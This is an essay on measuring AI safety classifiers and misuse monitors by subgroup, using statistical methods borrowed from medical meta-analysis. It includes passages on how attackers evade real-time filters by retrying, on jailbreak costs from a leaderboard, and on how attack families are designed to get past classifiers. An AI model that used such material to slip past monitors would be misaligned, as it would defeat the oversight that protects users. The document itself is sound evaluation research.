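All of these checklists depend on what researchers have recorded, but a dataset can also contain subsets that nobody has recognised, a problem called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied it in medical imaging. One of their examples is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a large public collection of chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUROC was 0.94 on those patients and 0.77 on patients without a drain.

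Patients without a drain need the classifier most, because nobody has treated them yet. The dataset had no label for drains, so breaking down the results by its existing labels would not have revealed the difference. A radiologist had to review the images and record which ones showed a drain.

A well-known role-play template can mark jailbreaks in the same way. Recall may be much lower on attacks without the template, and nobody will know unless someone has labelled which prompts use it.

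Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to search for subgroups. In the first, schema completion, experts list the subgroups that might matter and label the test set to match. This gives a recall for every listed subgroup, and the evaluator can plan the breakdowns in advance. The method takes a lot of labelling and can't find a subgroup that none of the experts thought of.

In error auditing, someone reads the harmful prompts that the classifier missed and looks for something they share. This takes little effort because there are far fewer misses than prompts, and it can reveal patterns that nobody expected. But it works only if the reader notices the pattern. A reader who doesn't know Zulu might notice that many of the misses are in another language but not that they all use the same translation trick.

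The third approach uses an algorithm to group similar examples, usually by a model's internal features, and compares error rates between the groups. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and 40 of the 50 misses fall in one cluster of 60 prompts. Recall in that cluster is 33%, compared with 99% elsewhere. Someone still has to read the 60 prompts to find out what they have in common. The method can also miss a small subgroup without any sign of failure, because the subgroup may be scattered over several clusters. This is more likely if the features come from the classifier under test, which may miss those prompts because it doesn't represent what sets them apart.

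Evaluators who search through errors will nearly always find a group with a low score, because some groups do badly by chance. STARD's distinction between planned and exploratory analysis applies to these searches. An evaluator who finds a weak subgroup by reading misses or clustering prompts should collect new prompts of the same kind and measure recall on those. A real weakness will appear again, and the evaluator can then add the subgroup to the planned breakdowns for the next test.

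### Whether the guidelines worked

Reporting improved slightly after STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite a mean gain of 1.4 items after the 2003 version (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues (2020) checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound in emergency medicine, critical care and anaesthesia. On average, the studies reported 19.7 of the 30 items, or 66%. This figure is slightly high because the reviewers gave full credit for any item that didn't apply.

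*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined the journal *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017. The mean number of STARD items reported per study rose from 15.1 of 29 in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019. This mean hides differences between items, and the items that matter for pooling did not all improve. The table gives the share of studies that reported each of them.

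| Item | Ultrasound studies | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12a: cut-off | 85% | 45% | 49% |
| 12a: whether chosen in advance | 47% | – | – |
| 17: analyses of variability | 45% | 50% | 67% |
| 17: whether planned in advance | 9% | – | – |
| 20: who took part | 88% | 55% | 61% |
| 21a: severity | 85% | 93% | 86% |
| 21b: alternative diagnoses | 54% | 76% | 67% |
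| 23: cross tabulation | 61% | 10% | 19% |
| 24: estimates with precision | 92% | 50% | 65% |

The two teams divided and scored the items differently, so the ultrasound column isn't directly comparable with the others. For instance, Stahl and colleagues scored items 12a and 17 each as a whole. In *European Radiology*, the share of studies that included the cross tabulation doubled, but four in five still omitted it. Among the ultrasound studies, 33 analysed variability but only seven reported whether they had planned to, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a result was predicted or found by chance.

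Journal requirements may improve reporting. In the ultrasound review, studies in journals that endorse STARD reported 20.5 items on average, compared with 18.6 in other journals. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* examined the journal *Radiology*, which made STARD compulsory. The share of studies that reported how they had sampled their patients rose from 56% in 2015 to 93% in 2019. In *European Radiology*, which only encouraged the use of STARD, the share rose from 45% to 54%. These before-and-after comparisons cover a few dozen papers, and journals that enforce a checklist may differ in other ways, so the results suggest but don't prove that making STARD compulsory improves reporting.

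Korevaar and colleagues, who wrote STARD, say experience since 2003 has convinced them that a checklist alone isn't enough, and they propose templates for authors and ready-made comments for peer reviewers. Safety evaluations have an advantage here, because the software that computes a pooled score can also print the counts for every recorded subgroup.

Reporting performance by subgroup is still rare in medical AI, the part of medicine closest to AI safety. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age group or ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also reported the product's performance for the same groups. Eight studies reported both for race or ethnicity, fewer than for sex or age.

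More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report subgroup results. The odds rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so the data are consistent with either no change or a slow improvement. Sponsorship by the manufacturer made no clear difference either. Regulators' documents can also lack subgroup results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of the products approved in Japan. Three products had results by make of scanner, and for one, a lung nodule detector, false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient.

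Walston and colleagues use the masking bound, under another name, to show how low the missing figures could be. Studies of one widely tested product, Lunit Insight CXR, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. It could be zero for a group that makes up 14% of patients, which was the typical share of Asian patients in the datasets that recorded ethnicity. The calculation assumes that each group makes up the same share of sick patients as of all patients. Walston and colleagues don't suggest that the product performs that badly.

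Publishing the breakdowns would not always show whether accuracy differs between groups, because many of the groups are small. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 139 patients with the disease in each group. By a similar calculation, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small to compare men with women. The smallest attack family in Tehabsim and colleagues' study had 19 prompts.

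## Measuring how far subgroups differ

A classifier's measured recall will differ between attack families even if its true recall is the same on all of them, because each family is a limited sample of prompts. Medical researchers face the same problem in meta-analysis, when they combine several studies of one treatment or test. They call the variation that remains after allowing for sampling error heterogeneity. Their methods also work on a safety classifier's test set, treating each subgroup as a study.

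### Q and tau-squared

Take the six datasets in Fomin's collection that contain only harmful prompts. Meta-analysts usually convert a proportion such as recall, r, to its logit before combining it with others:

y = ln(r / (1 − r))

A recall of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so an interval calculated on this scale never extends past 0% or 100% when converted back to recall. With N prompts and recall r, the sampling variance of the logit y is about v = 1 / (N r (1 − r)), and the dataset's weight is w = 1/v.

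| Dataset | Prompts | Recall | Logit | Weight | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 90.8% | 2.29 | 43 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 42.8% | −0.29 | 98 | 174 |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 98.9% | 4.50 | 11 | 137 |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 71.4% | 0.91 | 2,042 | 34 |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 1,654 | 155 |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 55.8% | 0.23 | 255 | 167 |

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances of the logits from their weighted mean, ȳ:

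Q = Σ w_i (y_i − ȳ)², where ȳ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

If true recall were the same on all six datasets, Q would average about 5, one less than the number of datasets, and would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. Here Q is 734, so chance can't explain the differences in recall.

The confidence interval around a pooled score does not show how far subgroups differ. Pooled recall over the 23,120 prompts is 75.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.8% to 76.0%, and none of the six recalls lies inside that interval. Fomin reports a similarly narrow interval, 0.911 to 0.915, for the pooled AUROC of 0.912, although the AUROCs computed within individual datasets varied widely.

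Q grows with the number of prompts, so it is a poor measure of how large the differences are. Tau-squared (τ²) measures them directly. It is the variance of the true logits across subgroups, in a random-effects model where each subgroup has its own true recall and the logits follow a normal distribution. There are several ways to estimate it. The DerSimonian–Laird formula, which Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, say most reviewers used at the time, starts from Q. For k subgroups,

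τ² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_i − Σ w_i² / Σ w_i))

which gives 729 / 2,403, or 0.30. The Hedges–Olkin formula takes the plain variance of the logits and subtracts the average sampling variance:

τ² = variance of the y_i − mean of the v_i = 2.96 − 0.02 = 2.94

The two estimates differ by a factor of almost ten.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval converts τ² into a range of recalls. It is the range in which the true result for a new, comparable subgroup should fall. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of medical treatments, give this formula:

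M ± t √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the mean logit under the random-effects model, SE(M) is its standard error, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. An older version uses k − 2, which widens the interval a little.

| | DerSimonian–Laird | Hedges–Olkin |
|---|---|---|
| τ² | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Mean logit, converted to recall | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| 95% prediction interval (k − 1) | 46% to 95% | 4% to 99.8% |
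| 95% prediction interval (k − 2) | 43% to 95% | 3% to 99.9% |

The prediction interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from 72% to 86% with the DerSimonian–Laird estimate. Deeks and colleagues warn against quoting the mean and its confidence interval alone. With enough subgroups, that interval can be very narrow even when recall varies widely among them.

The estimates of τ² disagree because they weight the datasets differently. LLMail and Mosscap have 90% of the weight in the DerSimonian–Laird calculation, and their recalls are only 8 points apart. The Hedges–Olkin formula weights all six datasets equally, so the extreme results on HarmBench and InjecAgent affect its estimate much more. InjecAgent accounts for 61% of the squared deviations. The logit scale increases InjecAgent's influence because it stretches differences near 100%. An increase in recall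 from 90.8% to 98.9% is 2.2 logits, while the larger increase from 42.8% to 71.4% is only 1.2.

If all the recalls came from one normal distribution, the two formulas should give similar answers on average, so the tenfold gap suggests the model fits badly. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the default since 2024 in Cochrane's own software, gives about 2.87, close to the Hedges–Olkin figure. Deeks and colleagues cite simulation studies in which other methods, including REML, did better than DerSimonian–Laird. They also cite a comparison across Cochrane reviews in which the choice of method often changed the estimated heterogeneity substantially but seldom changed the mean much. Here too, the means are close, at 80.0% and 81.5%.

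The six datasets establish that recall varies far more than chance would allow, but not by how much. The Hedges–Olkin estimate falls from 2.9 to 1.0 when InjecAgent is left out. Each dataset also had its own probe, so the spread reflects differences between probes as well as between attacks. The six are not a random sample from a larger population, either. They range from password extraction to multilingual jailbreaks, so it is unclear what a comparable seventh dataset would contain.

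Deeks and colleagues encourage using prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, but warn that with few studies the intervals can be far too wide or far too narrow. For these six datasets, I would rather have the list of recalls than either interval. A prediction interval becomes more useful with twenty or thirty attack families, chosen by a stated rule and tested on one fixed classifier, though it still doesn't cover attacks designed against that classifier.

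### I-squared is a proportion

Most medical reviews report heterogeneity as I², which is the percentage of the observed variation that sampling error doesn't account for:

I² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / Q)

For the six datasets, I² is 729/734, or 99.3%. Deeks and colleagues' rough guide for trials of treatments counts 75% to 100% as considerable heterogeneity, though they warn that thresholds can mislead. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of statistical methods, says that fixed thresholds such as 50% lack theoretical justification.

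I² depends on subgroup size because it compares the real variation with the sampling error. If σ² is the typical sampling variance of a subgroup's logit, I² is about τ² / (τ² + σ²). As the subgroups get larger, σ² shrinks towards zero and I² approaches 100%, however small the real differences are. The next table assumes a typical recall of 90%.

| Range of true recall (middle 95% of subgroups) | Prompts per subgroup | I² |
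|---|---|---|
| 86% to 93% | 100 | 26% |
| 86% to 93% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 56% to 98% | 20 | 64% |

The classifier in the last row is far less consistent than the one in the middle row but has a much lower I². Public attack datasets often contain thousands of prompts, so evaluators should expect an I² near 100% and can infer little from it about whether the differences matter.

Rücker and colleagues showed that I² rises with trial size, using data from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. I² was 18.6% in the original data. When they simulated trials with the same underlying heterogeneity, I² rose to 84.8% for trials 16 times as large and to 96.0% for trials 64 times as large. The estimates of τ² varied but did not grow with trial size. Rücker and colleagues recommend deciding whether to pool results by using τ² to judge whether the differences between trials are large enough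 to matter in practice.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, propose a percentage that doesn't depend on sample size. It replaces the sampling variance with a constant:

τ² / (τ² + π²/3)

The ratio was developed for comparing two treatments, but it also makes sense for the logit of recall. For the six datasets, it is 8% with the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ² and 47% with the Hedges–Olkin estimate. Using the ratio removes the effect of dataset size but not the uncertainty about τ².

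AI researchers have begun to use I² too. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treated each of 126 configurations of software-writing agents as a separate study and tested whether the same behaviour predicted success in each. It reported I² and also counted how many effects pointed in each direction. A lower error rate went with more solved tasks in 47 configurations and with fewer in 48. I² alone would not have shown this even split, because it measures disagreement regardless of direction.

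### Recall and specificity together

Some differences in recall come only from the choice of threshold. The classifier in the first invented example has a recall of 60%, 80% or 95%, depending on whether the threshold allows 1%, 5% or 25% false positives. If three teams tested this same classifier on the same kinds of prompt, each at a different one of these thresholds, a meta-analysis of recall would find large heterogeneity.

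Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies*, call this the threshold effect. Q and I² can't separate it from real differences in accuracy because each is calculated for one measure at a time. Naaktgeboren and colleagues therefore say reviewers should at least question using Q and I² for sensitivity and specificity.

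Cochrane has a separate handbook for reviews of test accuracy. It advises reviewers to expect heterogeneity and to model sensitivity and specificity together, then judge the spread from an ROC plot instead of from I². The usual choice is the bivariate model. For a safety classifier, let subgroup i have n_i harmful and m_i harmless prompts, with true recall r_i and true specificity s_i. Then

number of harmful prompts flagged ~ Binomial(n_i, r_i)

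number of harmless prompts not flagged ~ Binomial(m_i, s_i)

(logit r_i, logit s_i) ~ Normal, with means μ_r and μ_s, variances τ_r² and τ_s², and correlation ρ

The logit is infinite when recall is 100%, and two of Fomin's other classifiers caught 100.0% of InjecAgent. Using the counts directly avoids this problem.

When thresholds vary, ρ tends to be negative, because a lower threshold raises recall and reduces specificity. The variance in recall among subgroups with the same specificity is

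τ_r² (1 − ρ²)

If τ_r² is 1 and ρ is −0.8, the variance in recall that remains after accounting for specificity is 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of the variance in recall is therefore associated with differences in specificity, as it would be if the subgroups lay on one ROC curve at different thresholds. The fitted model also gives a prediction region, an area on the ROC plot that should contain the true recall and false-positive rate of a comparable new subgroup.

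If a classifier's scores run higher on some sources than on others, a single threshold will produce both higher recall and a higher false-positive rate on the high-scoring sources. Recalibrating by source might help in that case. But if a source has low recall and a high false-positive rate, that suggests a weakness in the classifier itself.

The model requires harmful prompts and matching harmless prompts for each subgroup. It can't be applied to the six datasets in the worked example because they contain no harmless prompts, and it can't be applied to attack families unless the evaluator supplies matching harmless prompts for each. The model also has five parameters, and estimating them takes more than a handful of subgroups. With only a few subgroups, an evaluator can still plot each one's recall against its false-positive rate.

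### How medical reviews investigate differences

Measuring heterogeneity doesn't explain it, so medical reviewers look for causes by comparing groups of studies or using meta-regression, which relates the results to characteristics such as patients' ages or the test's cut-off. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests published in 2024 and found that 61 used one or both methods.

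The 100 meta-analyses had a median of only 10 studies, and those that investigated heterogeneity typically had about six per subgroup. Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each characteristic examined, and say that even this is too few when the characteristic is unevenly distributed. By that standard, a benchmark with twelve attack families could test only one explanation for its differences in recall, such as whether the attack is in English.

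Of the 61 investigations, 43 had a published protocol, but only 19 of those protocols specified the whole investigation in advance. Investigations planned in advance covered fewer characteristics. Investigations that reported a statistically significant difference covered more, as would be expected if some of the findings were due to chance.

Reviewers have also been slow to drop I². According to *Heterogeneity in Systematic Reviews of Medical Imaging Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies*, 185 of 242 reviews used it, and 122 of those also fitted the bivariate model, which I² doesn't suit. Of the 53 meta-analyses from 2012 that Naaktgeboren and colleagues examined, 31 reported I², seven reported τ² and only three gave a prediction interval or region. Evaluators of safety classifiers could use the better methods from the start.

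### Small subgroups

Individual subgroup results also need confidence intervals. The textbook interval for a proportion, r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n), works badly for small samples and for recalls near 0% or 100%. In the invented example where a classifier catches 2 of 20 prompt injections, the interval runs from −3% to 23%. If the classifier caught all 20, the interval would have zero width at 100%, even though 20 prompts can't prove that the classifier never fails.

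The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 out of 20, this gives a range of 3% to 30%. Even this small sample shows that the classifier misses most injections of this kind. Confirming that a classifier does well takes many more prompts.

| Caught | Measured recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
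| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

When a classifier catches every prompt in a subgroup, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent prompts is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

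q = 3/n

An evaluator therefore needs about 300 prompts with no misses to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The same calculation gave the 299 harmless prompts needed to guarantee a 1% false-positive budget. The smallest family in Tehabsim and colleagues' study has 19 prompts, so a classifier that catches all of them could still have a miss rate of about 15% for that family.

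### The lowest of many noisy scores

Worst-subgroup recall also tends to understate the true minimum, because the lowest of many estimates is usually low partly by chance. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of exactly 90% on each of 20 subgroups, and the evaluator tests 50 prompts from each. Each subgroup will have 5 misses on average, but the subgroup with the most misses will have 9.3 on average, so the expected minimum recall is 81.5%. There is a 39% chance that at least one subgroup will score 80% or lower.

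The size of the bias depends on how the evaluator divides the data. The expected minimum would be about 87.5% with 500 prompts in each of the 20 subgroups, and about 78% with 100 subgroups of 50. An evaluator who reports a finer breakdown will therefore tend to publish a lower minimum for the same classifier, which unfortunately gives evaluators a reason to report less detail.

A simple remedy is to split each subgroup's prompts in half at random, use one half to find the worst subgroup, and use the other to measure recall on it. In the example, the second measurement would average 90%, because the chance misses that made the subgroup look worst don't affect the other half. If the classifier really does fail on the subgroup, recall will be low in the second half too. Each measurement uses only half the prompts, though, so collecting new ones for the worst few subgroups is better where possible.

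### Partial pooling

Statisticians have another way to deal with noisy subgroup estimates. A hierarchical model estimates every subgroup's recall at once and moves each estimate towards the overall mean, with the largest adjustments for the smallest subgroups. This is called partial pooling. In its simplest form, the adjusted logit is

B_i y_i + (1 − B_i) μ, where B_i = τ² / (τ² + v_i)

A large subgroup has a small sampling variance v_i, so B_i is close to 1 and its estimate barely moves. If τ² is zero, every estimate moves all the way to the mean. Moving them that far would be right for the 20 subgroups with identical recall, and it would remove the bias in the minimum.

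The adjustment is reasonable for an ordinary noisy result. Suppose mean recall is 90% and τ is 0.5. If the classifier catches 41 of 50 prompts in a subgroup, or 82%, the subgroup's adjusted recall is 85%.

Now suppose the classifier catches 2 of 20 prompts in a new attack family. The formula gives an adjusted recall of 70%. A model that uses the counts directly does better but still gives about 52%. Both adjustments hide most of a severe failure, even though the upper end of the Wilson interval for the raw result is 30%.

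The error comes from assuming that the new family is drawn from the same distribution as the others. That assumption is often doubtful for attacks, because someone may have designed the new family to get past classifiers that stop the old ones. A distribution with heavier tails helps because extreme results are more plausible under it, so the model moves them less toward the average. Evaluators can also pool only among similar families, such as different translation attacks. Whatever model they use, they should publish the raw counts next to the adjusted estimates and treat a large gap as a reason to test more prompts.

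### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume that the prompts in a subgroup are independent, but attack datasets often contain many versions of the same request or template. A classifier that catches one version will probably catch the others, so the number of prompts overstates how much evidence there is.

Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect. If the prompts come in clusters of m and the results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

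n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

Suppose a subgroup has 500 prompts, ten versions of each of 50 requests, and ρ, the correlation between results for versions of the same request, is 0.5. The effective sample size is 500/5.5, or about 91. At a measured recall of 90%, the margin of error is then about 6 points instead of under 3. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can estimate the margin of error with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws requests at random, keeping all versions of each together, and recalculates recall each time.

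The 500 SAA prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' study are an extreme case because they all make the same request. If we treat the prompts as independent, one catch in 500 gives a Wilson interval of 0.04% to 1.1% for the catch rate, but that interval applies only to this request.

Fomin's audit for duplicates also found that prompts in the same dataset tend to resemble each other. The average similarity between prompts, measured using text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), was 0.635 within datasets and 0.545 between them. Some clustering is therefore likely in the worked example, but it wouldn't change the main result. If clustering reduced every dataset's effective size to a tenth of its actual size, Q would still be about 73, and chance alone would rarely produce a Q above 11.1.

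### Correcting for multiple comparisons

The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for a weakness. It divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 subgroups each test uses a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. The table shows both thresholds for subgroups of 50 prompts, in a test of whether recall is below 90%.

| Rule for flagging a subgroup | Chance of at least one false flag if all 20 have 90% recall | Chance of flagging a subgroup with 70% recall |
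|---|---|---|
| 10 or more misses (uncorrected) | 39% | 96% |
| 13 or more misses (Bonferroni) | 2% | 78% |

The correction nearly eliminates false flags, but it makes the evaluator more likely to overlook a subgroup where the classifier misses three attacks in ten. With hundreds of subgroups, the evaluator can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false flags among the flagged subgroups rather than the chance of any false flag.

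In medicine, a false subgroup finding can deny patients a treatment that works, which is one reason Deeks and colleagues urge caution. For a safety classifier, a false flag usually leads only to some further testing, while attackers can continue to exploit a weakness that was overlooked. The uncorrected rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose which subgroups to retest. A published claim that a classifier is worse on one family than on others needs stronger evidence, either from a corrected test or from new prompts. With 200 new prompts, a measured recall of 70% has a Wilson interval of 63% to 76%, which leaves little doubt.

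Deeks and colleagues also warn against comparing subgroups by their separate significance tests. Suppose a developer wants recall above 80%, and the classifier catches 90% of both a family of 1,000 prompts and a family of 20. The large family passes the test, but the small one fails because its confidence interval reaches down to 70%. The results differ only because the small family provides less evidence. It is better to test the subgroups against each other, for example with Q. This requires that no prompt belongs to more than one subgroup, so an evaluator can compare languages with one another, or harm categories with one another, but can't put Zulu prompts and weapons prompts in the same test if some prompts are both.

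## What safety reports disclose and official guidance requests

Outsiders can run these calculations only if the evaluator publishes the counts for each subgroup. Most public information about companies' safety classifiers comes from company blog posts and from system cards (also called model cards), which describe developers' safety tests. The amount of detail varies widely, even within one company.

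### System cards and announcements

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has separate sections on offline evaluation, online evaluation and demographic performance. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. A pooled figure could easily have hidden this gap. If images tagged as Black made up 10% of the test set and recall on the rest were 88%, pooled recall would be about 85%.

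The card doesn't show whether competing classifiers have the same weakness, because their developers don't publish model cards. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that companies fear criticism or legal liability if they disclose a weakness like this one.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic does not say how much the false positives fell.

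A percentage change is also hard to interpret without a breakdown. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards had reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% across its products. If 85% of the old fallbacks came from everyday health questions and 15% from researchers, an update that removed all of the first group and none of the second would produce the same reduction, and the researchers would notice no improvement. The figure also counts fallbacks rather than false positives, so it doesn't show whether the classifier still catches as many harmful requests.

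The overall fallback rate has the same limitation. A commentary on the launch, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts it at about 5% for classifiers covering biology, cybersecurity and frontier model development. That average could include virologists who see fallbacks all day and historians who never see one.

In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compares an automated red-teaming system with people who had tried to get past its biological-weapons classifiers for a bounty, across eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations and won 23 of them. Because the result covers every combination, no average can hide a failure, but it doesn't show how often the classifiers caught either the system or the people.

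Recall also applies only to traffic that the classifier reads. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. If a classifier with 95% recall reads only 90% of the harmful traffic, its recall over all harmful traffic is 85.5%.

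Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini misuse probes is more informative than Anthropic's comparisons because it reports the share of prompts flagged in each of nine categories.

### Anthropic's self-assessment figures

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude responds to a user, the monitor adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. To test the method on Claude Fable 5, the team used a stronger classifier's verdicts as labels. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority.

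This is a fairly informative result. It gives an operating point, separates out the most urgent cases and names the source of the labels. But because the reference standard is another classifier, the 78% measures agreement with that classifier, not recall on harmful conversations. Suppose the reference classifier catches a share s of all harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. If self-assessment catches a share c of the harmful conversations that the reference misses, then

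recall = 0.78 s + c (1 − s)

With s = 0.8, recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

It will be near the low end if the two models miss the same things. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Anthropic trained Claude on example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. A model trained this way will probably pick up some of the stronger model's mistakes. However, Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so it must catch some things that other classifiers miss.

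The gap between 78% and 94% means that agreement on the less urgent conversations is below 78%. If high-priority conversations make up a share h of those the reference flags, agreement on the rest is

(0.78 − 0.94 h) / (1 − h)

That is 76% if h is 10%, 71% if it is 30% and 62% if it is half.

The masking bound applies to both figures, so self-assessment could miss an entire type of harm that makes up 22% of all flagged conversations, or 6% of high-priority ones. Tests described by 凤凰网 make this less likely for at least two types, cyberattacks and financial fraud. When Anthropic removed examples of either type from the training data, the share of that type caught hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% or higher.

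Model size made a much larger difference. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, so the result for Fable 5 may not hold for a smaller Claude model. Since 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, the two figures evidently come from different models or test sets.

The false-positive rate also depends on the reference classifier. If self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the reference missed, the evaluation counts that flag as a false alarm. If the reference flags one conversation in 1,000, self-assessment will raise about 13 false alarms for every conversation it correctly flags.

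Anthropic reduces this burden by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to the safety team. It would therefore be useful to report recall per account as well as per conversation. In one investigation, the monitor found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one customer. An average over conversations could give that customer as much weight as 100,000 customers with one violation each.

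All of these figures describe people who can't tell that the monitor has flagged them. When Anthropic tested the method as a real-time filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers could see what the filter blocked and try again. Anthropic uses the method for offline monitoring instead.

### A score that requires every label to match

In its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI describes two models that read a written policy and decide whether content breaks it. The main internal test gives a model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly for every policy.

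| Model | Items with every label correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A model that scores 46.3% could still get most labels right. If errors on different policies were independent and equally common, the score would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. The model could also be perfect on every policy except one and 46.3% accurate on that one. The report doesn't give results by policy that would distinguish these cases.

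A strict score can still hide a failure on a rare policy. If 1% of the items break a policy on biological weapons, a model that never applies this policy loses at most one percentage point. The score also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. OpenAI doesn't report the false-positive rate or the number of test items.

On two public benchmarks, the larger model has F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI says the model's small lead over Safety Reasoner on the first benchmark is not statistically significant, but gives no confidence intervals.

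The report's detailed breakdowns cover the models' behaviour as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against. In tests based on realistic conversations, the smaller model's safety score ranges across 11 categories from 0.585 for non-violent illicit requests to 0.967 for sexual content involving minors. Another table gives results for translated general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Yoruba. OpenAI acknowledges that these language results don't directly measure classification, and a company considering the model as a filter can't learn from the report how well it recognises harmful content in Yoruba.

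Academic papers on guard models often show more of the variation, since many report an F1 score for each benchmark next to the average. If they also reported recall and the false-positive rate, readers could tell whether a guard with a low score misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Outside evaluators can test several companies' models in the same way. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on leading models. They assembled 1,000 at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The team tested each model's safeguards as a whole, including any classifiers. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each. A jailbreak counts as universal in a domain if it works on at least 75% of that domain's requests, and the team never pooled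 requests from different domains.

The headline figures combine the domains. In the random search, finding a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table gives separate costs for the two weaker models and the share of successful jailbreaks that the automated grader missed. The table's costs assume an attacker who screens each jailbreak on eight requests before testing it further, so they aren't comparable with the $58 and $278.

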